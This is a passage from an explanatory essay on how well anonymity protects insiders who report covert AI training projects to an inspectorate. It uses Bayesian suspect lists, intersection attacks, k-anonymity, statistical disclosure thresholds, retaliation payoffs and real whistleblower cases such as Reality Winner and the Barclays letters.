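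For Ana, Θ is two thirds, so 1/Θ is 1.5. Her anonymity set contains three people by a simple count, 2.4 by average uncertainty and 1.5 in the worst case. The worst-case figure seems the most relevant to her decision about whether to report, because it reflects the chance that the managers will pick her.

The highest probability also has a limitation. Díaz and colleagues considered a similar measure and objected that a person can have a probability below one half and still stand out from a large crowd. A person with a probability of 10 percent might be fairly safe among ten equal suspects. But if a thousand colleagues share the other 90 percent equally, he is more than a hundred times as suspect as any of them, and the managers may well investigate him first.

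### What follow-up answers add

An inspectorate will often need more than one message from a source, and managers who obtain the whole correspondence can combine the answers to narrow the list of suspects. Suppose Clara's first report mentions only the project and the building, which leaves 22 suspects. The inspectorate asks when training started, and her answer reduces the list to nine. It then asks whether the declaration is accurate, and her answer reduces the list to three.

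Researchers call this an intersection attack, and mostly study it in network traffic. *Seeking Anonymity in an Internet Panopticon* gives the example of a dissident who publishes an anonymous blog about corruption in one city. The government notes when each post appears and makes local internet providers hand over records of who was online at those times, without ever breaking the encryption or gaining access to the blog's server. Thousands of people may have been online for any one post, but nearly all of them will have been offline for at least one of the others, so after enough posts only the dissident will have been online for all of them.

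*Progressive Pruning* (2024) offers a way to compare how much anonymity different system designs lose to such attacks, but it does not measure how safe any design is in absolute terms.

The attack works only if the attacker can tell that the messages have the same author. If the building, the start date and the false declaration had come from three different people, the overlap would mean nothing. According to *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (2013), some techniques promise anonymity even against an attacker who can monitor the whole network, provided that all messages are independent or that the group of users never changes. A channel for follow-up questions can't keep messages independent, since its purpose is to continue a conversation with the same source. Berendt and Schiffner point out that the login an anonymous reporter uses to return to her case is effectively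 a pseudonym. A well-designed system can generate it so that it links her messages to each other but not to her. This hides her name, but the attacker only needs the link between the messages.

*Hang With Your Buddies* presents a system called Buddies that lets users control how quickly they lose anonymity in this way. This is feasible because a computer can track which users are online. The inspectorate has no comparable way to know how many people could have answered its last question, so it would have much more trouble warning Clara that her next answer will leave only three suspects.

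Clues don't have to rule anyone out to be dangerous in combination. *Stealthy Traffic Analysis of Low-Latency Anonymous Communication Using Throughput Fingerprinting* (2011) credits Danezis with a statistical version of the attack. To see how it works, suppose that the managers suspect nine people equally and then read four messages from one source. Each message contains a detail that is three times as likely to come from one particular engineer as from any of the other eight people. After the first message, the engineer's posterior is 3/(3 + 8), or 27 percent. After the fourth, if the details are independent, it is

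3⁴ / (3⁴ + 8) = 81/89 ≈ 91%

None of the details proves anything by itself, and all nine people are still on the list.

### How the same reasoning can accuse the wrong person

In this version of the story Clara wrote the report, so Ana, the managers' main suspect, is innocent. If Ana's posterior is 67 percent, managers who always dismiss such a suspect will be wrong about a third of the time. A court might not accept that error rate, but managers who only want to stop further reports might. If they dismiss Ana, Ben and Clara together, they are sure to punish at least two innocent people.

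The figures can also be wrong, most seriously if the real author isn't on the list. Suppose the source is Dan, a technician and one of the nine people who know the building and the start date. He found a copy of the false declaration on a printer. No record shows that he read it, so the managers give him a likelihood of zero. No later clue can raise his probability, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Bayes' rule then divides all the probability among Ana, Ben and Clara. Ana still gets 67 percent, although none of the three had anything to do with the report.

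An attacker can sometimes tell that this has happened. *The Cost of Stability* (2026), a study of intersection attacks on Tor, notes that an empty overlap means the target was missing from at least one of the sets. But the managers' overlap contains three plausible people, so they see no sign of a mistake.

Each time an investigator uses a fact to shorten the list, they may drop the author by mistake. Suppose the lists of people who know the building, the start date and the false declaration each have an independent 10 percent chance of omitting the author. The chance that the author is on all three lists is 0.9³, or 73 percent. The final list of three is therefore less likely to include the author than the original list of sixty, even though it looks much more precise. If the managers allowed for this, Ana's posterior would fall from 67 to 49 percent.

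Another easy mistake is to count the same clue twice. Perhaps the managers notice that Ana has seemed unhappy lately and triple her weight from four to twelve, which raises her posterior to 12/14, or 86 percent. But if she is unhappy because of the project she objected to, her mood adds little evidence beyond the objection itself. The managers can easily find several such clues about someone they already suspect, and the clues may all have the same innocent cause.

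Missing facts can mislead as well. Suppose Ana knows how many chips the training run uses, Ben and Clara don't, and the report doesn't mention the number. The managers might clear Ana, reasoning that she would have included it. Ben and Clara would then each have a 50 percent probability of being the author, about three times what they had before. But Ana may have written the report and left the number out because it would have pointed to her. She may also have forgotten it, or someone at the inspectorate may have thought it unimportant and left it out of a summary that was all the managers saw.

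Bayes' rule can account for an omission without ruling anyone out. If the managers think Ana would have left the number out half the time, they should halve her weight from four to two, which makes her posterior 50 percent. But that half is another guess, which depends on how careful they think she is, and a careful source is the most likely to have considered what an omission would suggest.

Most of these errors are likely to harm people who objected openly. Ana did, so the managers will suspect her first whether the author is Ana, Clara or Dan. If Clara knows about Ana's objection, she can foresee that her own report will probably bring trouble for Ana, which may deter her from sending it. Employees who understand how managers look for sources also have a reason to keep quiet in meetings, even if they never intend to report anything. The developer would then hear fewer objections while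 it could still change its plans.

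## What does k-anonymity promise, and how large a group is enough?

Three suspects may be too few to protect an insider, and privacy researchers have a standard way of setting a minimum, called k-anonymity. A set of records has k-anonymity if every record fits at least k people equally well, where k is chosen in advance. The idea comes from work on medical data and needs some changes before it applies to an insider's report.

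### From medical records to reports

In the 1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees shared medical records covering about 135,000 people, believing the data were anonymous. In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) describes buying the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and using it to find the record of the state's governor, William Weld. Six people on the list had his date of birth. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. The medical records also included date of birth, sex and ZIP code, so anyone with both datasets could look up his diagnoses.

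Date of birth, sex and ZIP code are quasi-identifiers, details that rarely identify a person on their own but often do in combination. In one city's list of 54,805 voters, 12 percent had a unique date of birth, but 69 percent had a unique combination of date of birth and five-digit ZIP code. Samarati and Sweeney (1998) give these figures in *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* and propose k-anonymity, the rule that every combination of quasi-identifiers in released data must fit at least k people.

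A data holder can meet the rule in two ways. Generalisation replaces a value with a less specific one, so that ZIP codes 02138 and 02139 both become 02130, and divorced and widowed patients both become "once married". Suppression leaves a value out. Both make the data less useful, so Samarati and Sweeney look for the "minimal" generalisation, which distorts the data no more than is needed to reach k.

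Each fact in a whistleblower's report can also be a quasi-identifier. The report's k is the number of people who knew all the facts in it. This table applies the rule to the earlier example, in which sixty people know about a covert project, on the assumption that only Ana, Ben and Clara know about the false declaration.

| Facts in the report | People who fit | k = 5? | k = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
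| Project, building, start date, false declaration | 3 | No | No |
| Project, building, start date | 9 | Yes | No |
| Project, building | 22 | Yes | Yes |
| Project, false declaration | 3 | No | No |

Clara must drop the false declaration to reach k = 5, and the start date as well to reach k = 20. Dropping the other facts instead would not help, as the last row shows.

She could also generalise the date by giving only the season. Suppose training began on 14 March, and 15 of the 22 people who know the building also know that training began in the spring. A report that gives the building and "spring" fits those 15 people, which is enough for k = 5 but not for k = 20.

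This all assumes that Clara can count the people who fit, a step Samarati and Sweeney avoided. They thought a hospital couldn't find out how many people in the outside world match each record, so they counted within the released table instead. If at least k rows share the same values, and each row is a different person, at least k people in the world must match. This shortcut doesn't work for a report, which is a table with one row. Clara needs the outside count, which Sweeney calls a k-map, and to get it she would have to know who else has learned each fact.

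Software can estimate k for some texts. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) used language models to estimate how many people in the world fit the personal details in Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. Its method, BRANCH, estimates how common each detail is among people who share the related details, then multiplies these proportions by a population. The result was within a factor of five of the human annotators' answer about 73 percent of the time. For Clara, a factor of five is the difference between three suspects and 15. The method also relies on population statistics the models have learned, and nobody publishes statistics on who knows about a secret training run.

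*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) notes that estimating k for free text is difficult partly because the details depend on one another. The sixty-person example shows how large the resulting error can be. Someone who treated the building, the start date and the false declaration as independent would multiply the proportions who know each one:

60 × (22/60) × (9/60) × (3/60) ≈ 0.17 people

In fact three people fit, because those who know about the false declaration also know the rest. The estimate can also be too high. If about half the project knows each of two facts, and knowing one is independent of knowing the other, 15 people would know both. But if each fact is known to a separate team, the only person who knows both may be the manager who runs the two teams.

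### Why k overstates the protection

If the managers suspect everyone equally, Clara can take k = 5 to mean that each person has at most a 20 percent chance of being the author, and k = 20 to mean at most 5 percent. But Ana, who objected to the project, is four times as suspect as each of her colleagues, so her probability in a group of n people is 4/(n + 3). The group would need 17 people to bring that down to 20 percent and 77 to bring it down to 5 percent, which is more than the 60 people on the whole project.

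The attacker's outside knowledge matters just as much. Samarati and Sweeney's guarantee holds only if the data holder has listed every detail that a recipient could look up in another source. They admit that data holders can't allow for every possible link, because there are far too many semi-public and private sources, such as occupational lists. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* makes the more general point that any personal information the attacker has about someone can serve as a quasi-identifier. For example, if nine people fit a report but six of them are on a flight without internet access when it arrives, managers who know about the flight have three suspects left, even though the report doesn't mention it.

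Sweeney suggests that policies and contracts can limit what recipients do with the data. A hospital can make researchers sign such a contract, but Clara can't make her managers sign one. The hospital also starts with more information than the researchers, while Clara starts with less than her managers.

A second release can undo the protection of the first. Sweeney describes two versions of the same medical table, each satisfying k = 2. One blurs some ZIP codes and the other some birth dates. Both list the patients' medical problems, so a reader can match the rows and recover combinations that fit only one person. She calls this a complementary release attack.

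An inspectorate could make this mistake with Clara's report. Suppose it tells one meeting of treaty members which building the report names, and tells another when training began. Twenty-two people know which building it is, and perhaps twenty know the start date, including some who don't know the building. Each briefing would satisfy k = 20 by itself, but only nine people know both facts. Sweeney's remedy is to base every later release on the first one, so that nothing more specific appears. The inspectorate can follow that rule in its briefings, but Clara can't when she answers follow-up questions.

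Even plain counts can reveal confidential information. If the inspectorate announced 14 reports from a country, and a separate table showed that 13 of them concerned declared sites, the country's government could subtract and learn that somebody had reported an undeclared one. Statisticians call this differencing. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, explains that it has no theoretical solution, because an office would need to know every other table, past or future, produced from the same data.

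Critics of k-anonymity also pointed out that everyone in a group may share the same secret. If all five patients who match a clerk's details have the same disease, her employer learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. One refinement, l-diversity, requires each group to contain a variety of diagnoses. Another, t-closeness, requires the mix in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table.

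Neither refinement can be applied to a single report, because the secret is who wrote it, and exactly one person in the group did. But the criticism still applies in part, because managers can learn something about a whole group without identifying the author. Once they know that the author is one of nine people, they could cut all nine off from sensitive files.

### The minimum sizes that statistical offices and employers use

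Organisations that publish statistics about people have to choose a minimum group size. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for British officials, treats a figure based on three or more people as safe even if a reader may know who took part. With one person, the figure reveals that person's answer. With two, each can subtract their own answer and learn the other's. With three, a person who subtracts their own answer is left with two answers, either of which could have come from either of the other two people.

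Ritchie argues that three is the only minimum with an objective basis, and that it assumes respondents don't work together to identify someone else. The British guidance concedes that the assumption may fail if the information is valuable enough to attract "a highly motivated intruder".

Many organisations use ten instead. According to Ritchie, a research laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics raised its minimum from three to ten in 2003. Simulations, since lost, had suggested that the risk from differencing became negligible somewhere above five, but the laboratory chose ten mainly because it was high enough to avoid questions and researchers would accept it. Other laboratories followed, and Ritchie knows of no justification for ten beyond its popularity. Secure research facilities in the UK public sector now use minimums from three to thirty.

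He also found that raising the minimum can increase the risk. If one table hides a small number but another gives the total, a reader can work out the hidden number by subtraction. With a lower minimum, the number would not have needed hiding.

Staff surveys are closer to Clara's situation, because the people who read the results are the respondents' own managers. The polling company Gallup produces no report for groups of fewer than four, according to its *Can I identify a specific employee's survey responses?*. Viva Glint, Microsoft's survey software, requires five by default so that managers can't identify who responded, according to Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*. The Cabinet Office's *Privacy notice* gives a minimum of ten for British civil servants. Derbyshire County Council's *2025 employee survey* (2025) also uses ten, and generalises by adding the answers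 from any smaller team to the results for the next tier up. The Partnership for Public Service, which surveys US federal employees, withholds results for demographic groups of fewer than thirty.

These rules don't reassure everyone. OPM (2024), the US government's personnel office, withheld demographic results based on fewer than four responses, but its help centre still received questions about confidentiality, particularly from members of small subgroups.

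The minimums also work much better for scores than for words. Viva Glint displays written comments only if at least ten people respond, but Microsoft's *Manager Quick Guide* explains that this minimum counts respondents, not comments, so if only one of the ten writes something, the manager sees it. The Cabinet Office exempts comments from its minimum and lets each organisation's survey manager decide who may read them. Great Place To Work, a survey company with a minimum of five, refuses to promise true anonymity, because an employee might begin a comment with "As the only llama wrangler". Clara's report consists almost entirely of written text, which these rules protect least.

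The bigger problem is that the people who set these minimums were thinking of a reader who looks at a table, or of one curious colleague. The managers of a covert project can question every member of the group. Suppose that c innocent members pool what they know. They rule themselves out, which leaves k − c people. For at least two to remain,

k ≥ c + 2

With one curious respondent, the inequality gives the statisticians' minimum group size of three. But if everyone who is innocent cooperates fully with managers, c equals k − 1, only the source is left, and no value of k satisfies the inequality.

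That is the worst case, because it assumes that innocent people can prove their innocence. Someone who answered a survey knows her answer and can subtract it from the results. In an investigation, everyone, including the author, denies writing the report, so a denial is weak evidence. But an engineer might hand over her phone, or show that she was in hospital when the report arrived. Suppose that each innocent person has an 80 percent chance of clearing herself, independently of the others, and the source cannot clear herself.

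| Group size | Average number left | Chance that only the source is left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 41% |
| 20 | 4.8 | 1.4% |

A larger group helps, although the number of suspects falls from twenty to about five. Innocent people have a strong reason to cooperate, and anyone who refuses to hand over her phone on principle will look guilty. A source who prepared an alibi would be harder to identify than these figures suggest.

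### When does it pay to punish the whole group?

How large a group Clara needs depends on what her managers would do with their suspicions. Suppose that removing the source is worth 4 units to them, because she can then tell the inspectorate nothing more, and that each dismissal costs them 1 unit in lost work and recruitment. Dismissing all n suspects is certain to remove the source, provided that she is on the list, and gains them

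4 − n

This is positive for any group smaller than four. With exactly four people, the managers break even. If they instead dismiss one person who has a probability p of being the source, they gain on average

4p − 1

which is positive if p is above 25 percent. More generally, if removing the source is worth B and each dismissal costs C, it pays to dismiss anyone whose probability is above C/B, and it pays to dismiss a whole group if it has fewer than B/C members.

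If the managers think Ana, Ben and Clara each have a 33 percent probability of having written the report, they would gain by dismissing all three. If Ana's probability is 67 percent and the others' are 17 percent each, dismissing all three would still gain the managers 1 unit, but dismissing only Ana would gain them about 1.7. Clara, who wrote the report, would keep her job. If another report arrived that only Clara or Ben could have written, the managers would realise that they had dismissed the wrong person. Ben's and Clara's probabilities would each rise to 50 percent, and the managers would gain by dismissing them both.

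Unequal suspicion also changes how large a group has to be. When everyone is equally suspect, a group of four is just large enough to make dismissal unprofitable, because each person's probability is 25 percent. Ana is more suspect than average, so she needs a group of 13 before her probability falls to that level.

The figures of 4 and 1, like those in the next table, are invented for illustration. The answer changes completely depending on who the retaliator is.

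| Retaliator | Value of removing the source | Cost per person | Acts against anyone above | Punishes a whole group if it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in the example | 4 | 1 | 25% | fewer than 4 people |
| Company short of engineers | 4 | 3 | 75% | only 1 person |
| State that needs its engineers | 100 | 10 | 10% | fewer than 10 people |
| State that can detain them cheaply | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% | fewer than 200 people |

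The company that is short of engineers wouldn't fire two equally likely suspects to get rid of one leaker. The states have more to lose from another report, because it might bring sanctions or reveal a second site. A state that needs its engineers would punish all nine people who know the start date, but not all 22 who know the building. A state that loses little by detaining people, perhaps because it can make them keep working under guard, would gain by detaining all sixty. Leaving out the false declaration, the start date or even the building wouldn't protect Clara from that state.

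Besides dismissing or detaining someone, the company in the example could move her to another project or watch her more closely, and might lose only 0.2 units by doing so. If that removed the threat just as well, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 5 percent, so the company would do it to every member of a group smaller than twenty. A report with k = 5 could therefore protect an engineer's job but still leave her without the access she would need to report again.

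Managers who doubt that their list of suspects is complete should be more cautious. In the earlier example of incomplete lists, there was a 73 percent chance that the final three suspects included the source. Dismissing all three would bring an average gain of 0.73 × 4, or 2.92 units, which is slightly less than the loss of 3 units.

The calculation also assumes that each dismissal does the same harm. A project may continue without one engineer but halt if it loses three, so the managers might dismiss the main suspect and only watch the others. They could also threaten the whole group and dismiss nobody, hoping that Clara confesses to save Ben.

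Deterrence is harder to account for. If each dismissal is worth half a unit as a warning to other staff, whether or not the person is guilty, its net cost to the company in the example falls from 1 to 0.5. The company would then dismiss anyone more than 12.5 percent likely to be guilty, and any group smaller than eight. But punishing everyone can weaken the warning, because an engineer who expects to lose her job whenever anyone on the team reports has less to lose by reporting first. Dismissed staff also know about the project, and those who did nothing wrong have a grievance. A company would have to worry about what they might tell the inspectorate, whereas a state that detains them can keep them quiet.

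No value of k is therefore safe in general, because a retaliator whose ratio of B to C is higher than k will gain by punishing everyone in the group. The value of k also cannot exceed the number of people who know that the project exists, so generalisation and suppression cannot produce a k of ten on a team of six. An inspectorate that copied the staff surveys and refused to act on any report that fitted fewer than ten people would have to ignore every report from such a team. That includes reports from employees of the company short of engineers, even though that company might not have dismissed any of them.

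## What happened to insiders when few people could have known?

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues read the case studies of Public Concern at Work, a British charity now called Protect, and found that many employers had only a short list of people who could have reported them. The researchers give no count of the cases or of the people in each, and the charity chose which stories to publish, so this is only a general impression. The cases came from ordinary workplaces, usually a medium-sized business or a public body such as a hospital, and the whistleblowers were not experts in anonymity.

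The charity rarely advised people to leak documents anonymously. It usually helped them find an authority with the power to act. That makes sense if the authority is competent, but not every authority is. One British breast surgeon performed unnecessary and damaging operations on more than 1,000 patients over 14 years before anyone stopped him.

A whistleblower may also face retaliation from outside the organisation. Over 40 British construction firms each paid £3,000 a year for access to a secret blacklist of more than 3,000 people, including union activists, whistleblowers and workers who had raised safety concerns. In a field as small as AI hardware security, where the best specialists all know each other, a rumour might be enough to stop someone finding another job.

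### The whistleblowing game

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues modelled what they had learned as a game. Alice knows that her boss, Max, has done something wrong, and she can take the evidence to Duncan, a reporter. Tom, an ally of Max, can intimidate or jail people. Harry, a regulator, may be strong enough to protect Alice. The public, called "the World", may support either side or stay neutral. The researchers treat Max and Tom as a single player to keep the mathematics simple.

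Alice moves first and decides whether to leak. Duncan trusts her with probability w. If he does, the public's reaction affects whether Tom can suppress the story, and Tom then decides whether going after Alice is worth it. If the story gets out, Harry gives her strong protection with probability z, in which case she stays free whatever Tom does. If Harry's protection is weak and Tom pursues her, she goes to jail. The researchers solve the game backwards, from Tom's last decision to Alice's first. She leaks if her expected payoff exceeds the zero she gets from staying silent.

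The paper's payoffs are letters, not numbers, so the game can't be used to predict how often leaking is worthwhile. In the game, anonymity works by making Alice harder to find. In a tiny team she is easy to find, because Tom starts with only a handful of names.

An insider who reports to an inspectorate goes straight to Harry. Duncan and the public then drop out of the game, and Alice's fate depends on Tom's search and Harry's strength. Suppose that reporting is worth 10 units to her if she stays free and costs her 40 if she goes to jail. The original game assumes that Tom always finds her if he tries. If he instead picks the right person with probability q, her average payoff is

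10 − 50q(1 − z)

which is positive if q(1 − z) is below 0.2. The table shows how strong Harry has to be if Tom jails one suspect at random.

| People who could have reported | Chance that Tom picks Alice | Chance of strong protection she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | above 80% |
| 2 | 50% | above 60% |
| 3 | 33% | above 40% |
| 4 | 25% | above 20% |
| 5 | 20% | above 0% |

With these invented payoffs, each extra suspect reduces the protection Alice needs by 20 percentage points. But if Tom jails everyone on the list, q is 100 percent in every row, so Alice always needs a regulator who is more than 80 percent likely to protect her.

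This fits the researchers' conclusion that "the main constraints are often institutional". One of their examples is Harvey Weinstein, the film producer. In 2017 the New York Times reported that he had paid off at least eight women over some thirty years, and dozens more then accused him publicly. They had a better chance of being believed than before, though their encryption was no better. The researchers apply the same reasoning when they find a flaw in a payment system. They report it to banking regulators instead of the banks, because companies outside the technology industry sometimes respond with legal threats.

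### Reality Winner

In May 2017, Reality Winner, a contractor at a US government facility in Georgia, printed a top-secret intelligence report and mailed it to the news outlet The Intercept. In *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, FBI agent Garrick (2017) explained how the government found her.

On 30 May the outlet contacted the agency that had produced the report and gave it a copy. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and a search of their desk computers showed that only Winner had been in e-mail contact with the outlet. On 3 June she admitted to Garrick that she had sent it. The FBI arrested her the same day, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor in Georgia Charged With Removing and Mailing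 Classified Materials*. The offence carried a sentence of up to ten years.

Six people had printed the report. More may have read it on a screen, but the creases gave the agency a reason to check the printing records first. A typed summary of the same facts would not have revealed that the report had been printed.

The e-mails were weak evidence on their own. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, they consisted of a request for a podcast transcript and the outlet's confirmation. Suppose one employee in fifty had written to the outlet for an innocent reason. If 600 people had printed the report, the agency would have found about twelve such employees. Among five innocent people, it would have had a 90 percent chance of finding none, so Winner's e-mails made her stand out.

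On 1 June, a second contractor gave the agency another clue. A reporter had sent the contractor pictures of the document to check that it was genuine, and had mentioned that the envelope was postmarked in Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. Some critics also blamed the outlet for sharing pages with identifying printer dots, but Fortune (2017) judged the traces on Winner's work computer a far bigger giveaway. The affidavit doesn't show how much each clue mattered, because Garrick included only enough information to justify an arrest.

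The outlet exposed its source by asking whether a document was authentic, which journalists normally have good reason to do. An inspectorate would also want to check its evidence. If it showed a leaked file to the inspected party and asked for an explanation, it would give away the same kinds of clues.

### The Barclays letters

In June 2016 a director of the British bank Barclays received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to represent a long-term shareholder and raised concerns about a senior employee the bank had hired. The letter also criticised how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with concerns about the same man at a previous employer. Three days later, one of the bank's New York offices received a similar letter from people who said they worked for Barclays.

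Staley believed that a former colleague from outside the bank had written the first letter and that its allegations were false and malicious. According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, he asked the bank's security department to find the author. Senior colleagues told him to stop the next day, and he did. Less than two weeks later, he misunderstood an update from the compliance department, concluded that the bank no longer considered the letter a whistleblowing report, and started the search again.

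The security staff obtained the original envelope. Through contacts in the United States, they learned the date, time, place and cost of the postage. They tried but failed to get video footage of the person who had bought it, and on 3 August they told Staley that they had been unable to identify the author.

Staley never had a reliable list of suspects. The first letter concerned events at two companies, so its author could have been a current or former employee of either, or someone an employee had told. His guess that the author was an outsider may have been wrong, and the FCA criticised him for overlooking the real risk that employees had written both letters. Claiming to be a shareholder may therefore have protected the author, whether or not it was true. The second letter's writers revealed more about themselves. According to Bloomberg's *Details of Staley Allegations Are Revealed, Then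 Deleted, by DFS* (2018), they described themselves as concerned executives in the group that dealt with financial institutions. Staley didn't try to identify them, because he recognised that the bank's whistleblowing policy might protect employees.

The first author still came close to being found. Footage from a camera at the place that sold the postage might have been enough to identify the author, and a government looking for the source of a report about its own covert project would be much more likely than a bank's security department to get that footage.

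Barclays' investigators concluded that the allegations were unsubstantiated, and the FCA took no position on whether they were true. It nevertheless fined Staley £321,200 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined him another £321,230, according to its *Final Notice* (2018). Staley received a 30 percent discount on both fines for settling early. New York's financial regulator later fined the bank and its New York branch $15 million over allegations that included the search, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). Barclays also had to tell its British regulators every year until the end of 2020 about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, according to the Bank of England.

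The regulators punished Staley's search for the letter's author even though it failed. That gives other executives a reason not to try, which helps an author no matter how few people could have written the letter. But the regulators could do this because they had power over Staley and his bank. An inspectorate may have no power over the officials who run a state's covert project.

### The Norwegian lottery executive who stayed hidden

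Peer Jacob Svenkerud was communications director of Norsk Tipping, Norway's national lottery, which had 322 employees. In 2007 he told the chairman of the board that the chief executive was misusing company money. The chief executive had to leave within six months, and two outside investigations confirmed the allegations. But the public didn't learn who had reported him until a Norwegian newspaper named Svenkerud, 29 months after he first went to the chairman.

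People inside and outside the company tried to find the source during that time, and the chief executive called him the "unknown enemy". The secret lasted even though 17 other people knew it, according to *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery* (2025), the National Communication Association's summary of a study that Svenkerud co-wrote.

The 17 had to be remarkably discreet. Suppose they had all known from the start, and each had the same independent chance r of letting the secret out in any month. The chance that it would last 29 months is

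(1 − r)^(17 × 29) = (1 − r)^493

If r were 1 percent, the secret would have had less than a 1 percent chance of lasting. Even if r were 0.1 percent, it would have had about a 40 percent chance of coming out.

The study attributes their success partly to how little contact they had with one another. Most rarely or never spoke to the others, and when they did, they said almost nothing about Svenkerud. They also had different reasons to keep quiet. Some were personally loyal to him, some had a professional duty (one was his psychologist), and some cared about the outcome of the case. He and the chairman met in secret or disguised the purpose of their meetings, and made sure nobody overheard their phone calls.

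People also had reasons to suspect somebody else. Svenkerud was known to have a tense relationship with the chairman because he had objected years earlier to the chairman's conflict of interest in a business deal, so he seemed unlikely to confide in the chairman. His objection therefore helped to hide him, unlike Ana's in the invented example, which made her the main suspect. The Norwegian media also portrayed Svenkerud's department as inept at defending the company, which gave people little reason to think that its director was behind the scandal. When people asked him whether he was the whistleblower, he lied.

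The chairman knew Svenkerud's name from the beginning, so Svenkerud had confidentiality rather than anonymity. His confidentiality held because the chairman outranked the accused chief executive and wanted to keep Svenkerud at the company. After the chief executive left, he presumably also lost the access to staff and records that would have helped him identify Svenkerud. The managers of a covert training run would keep that access, and they would probably know which five people had worked on it. How many of the 322 employees knew about the chief executive's spending isn't public, so the case doesn't show that someone can stay hidden for 29 months in a group of five.

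The explanation also depends heavily on Svenkerud's own account. The researchers used a chapter he had written and 18 hours of interviews with him, along with annual reports and other records. He could describe his precautions in detail, but he was less able to know why the people looking for him had failed. He also said he felt alone and isolated the whole time he was hiding, even though 17 people knew.

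### What thirty well-known cases reveal

Individual cases can't show how often insiders escape detection. The closest thing to a broader sample is the 30 cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries, and come from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that works with whistleblowers.

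Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because the sources were unclear in some cases. At least 20 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of at least 43 percent.

The 13 percent who sought anonymity were four people, all of whom had it for a while. Winner later lost it, as did Chelsea Manning, who gave documents to WikiLeaks. The source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies, remained anonymous. Beri and Baker don't count the fourth, Tamm, as unmasked, because he had told the New York Times reporters protecting him that they didn't have to go to jail for him. They think it likely that the reporters then told the FBI about him. If he counts, three of the four lost their anonymity. Even if the figure is two in four, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 93 percent, so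 the sample is too small to give a useful estimate of the risk to an anonymous source.

The 13 percent is probably too low for whistleblowers in general. KPMG, an accounting firm that runs a reporting hotline, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that 80 percent of the people who contacted it in 2016 chose to be anonymous. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Anonymity of whistleblowers*, that includes some who gave KPMG their contact details but hid their names from their employer. Beri and Baker attribute their low figure partly to how they found their cases, because named people make better news stories and so are more likely to appear on lists of famous whistleblowers. They also think that stress may have kept some whistleblowers from planning carefully.

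Another reason may be that half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. Someone who has already complained to a manager under her own name has little anonymity left when an inspector arrives.

The sample leaves out people who kept quiet and people whose reports achieved nothing. Its reliance on famous cases is an even bigger problem for estimating how often anonymous sources are found. Suppose that 100 anonymous insiders report and their employers identify 30 of them. If half of the identified sources become publicly known cases, but only 5 percent of the others do, the public record will contain 15 identified sources and three or four who were never found. A researcher using that record would calculate an identification rate of about 81 percent, although the true rate was 30 percent.

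The public record can also make anonymity look safer than it was. Managers who privately guess the source can give her worse work or let her contract expire without saying why, so even she might not know that they identified her. The record also leaves out insiders who said nothing because they decided too few people knew the information, which may be the most common outcome in small groups.

The median organisation in Beri and Baker's dataset had 38,425 employees, partly based on estimates, or 26,921 counting only organisations with exact figures. These figures don't measure anonymity sets, which can be small even in a large organisation. Winner leaked a report from an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but only six people had printed it. Norsk Tipping was a much smaller organisation, yet the people searching for Svenkerud had 322 employees to consider. The dataset doesn't record how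 many people knew about each case of wrongdoing, which is the figure that would matter most for a covert AI project. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least a third were executives, which suggests that many belonged to fairly small groups within their large organisations.

An employer's size may still affect what people expect. The Australian inquiry heard that 92.5 percent of large organisations in one study accepted anonymous reports, compared with 60.7 percent of small ones. The researchers thought this was because anonymity is more feasible in a large organisation. That holds when many employees could have made the report, but not when it comes from a secret team of five.

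### How AI companies look for leakers

Most public information about leak investigations at AI companies concerns OpenAI and leaks to the press. OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a customised ChatGPT to match news articles with internal files. The Decoder suggests that this tool may be based on an AI agent that OpenAI's engineers have described publicly, which lets employees analyse company data and can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs. OpenAI has also advertised for an investigator to "detect, analyze, and mitigate potential insider threats by correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*.

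In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had found a recording device in one of its offices and dismissed the employee it believed had planted it. The FBI made an arrest. According to Exame's *OpenAI identifica funcionário suspeito de instalar gravador escondido em escritório* (2026), the company said its models had helped trace the device and identify the employee responsible. This is an alleged case of spying, not whistleblowing, and the accused engineer has been charged but not convicted. How much the models contributed is unclear. Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thinks people did the main investigative work.

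The criminal complaint alleges that someone used a chatbot account linked to the engineer to ask how to build and install an audio recorder. A whistleblower who asked her employer's chatbot how to contact an inspectorate could leave a similar record, and she might be the only one on her team of five to have asked.

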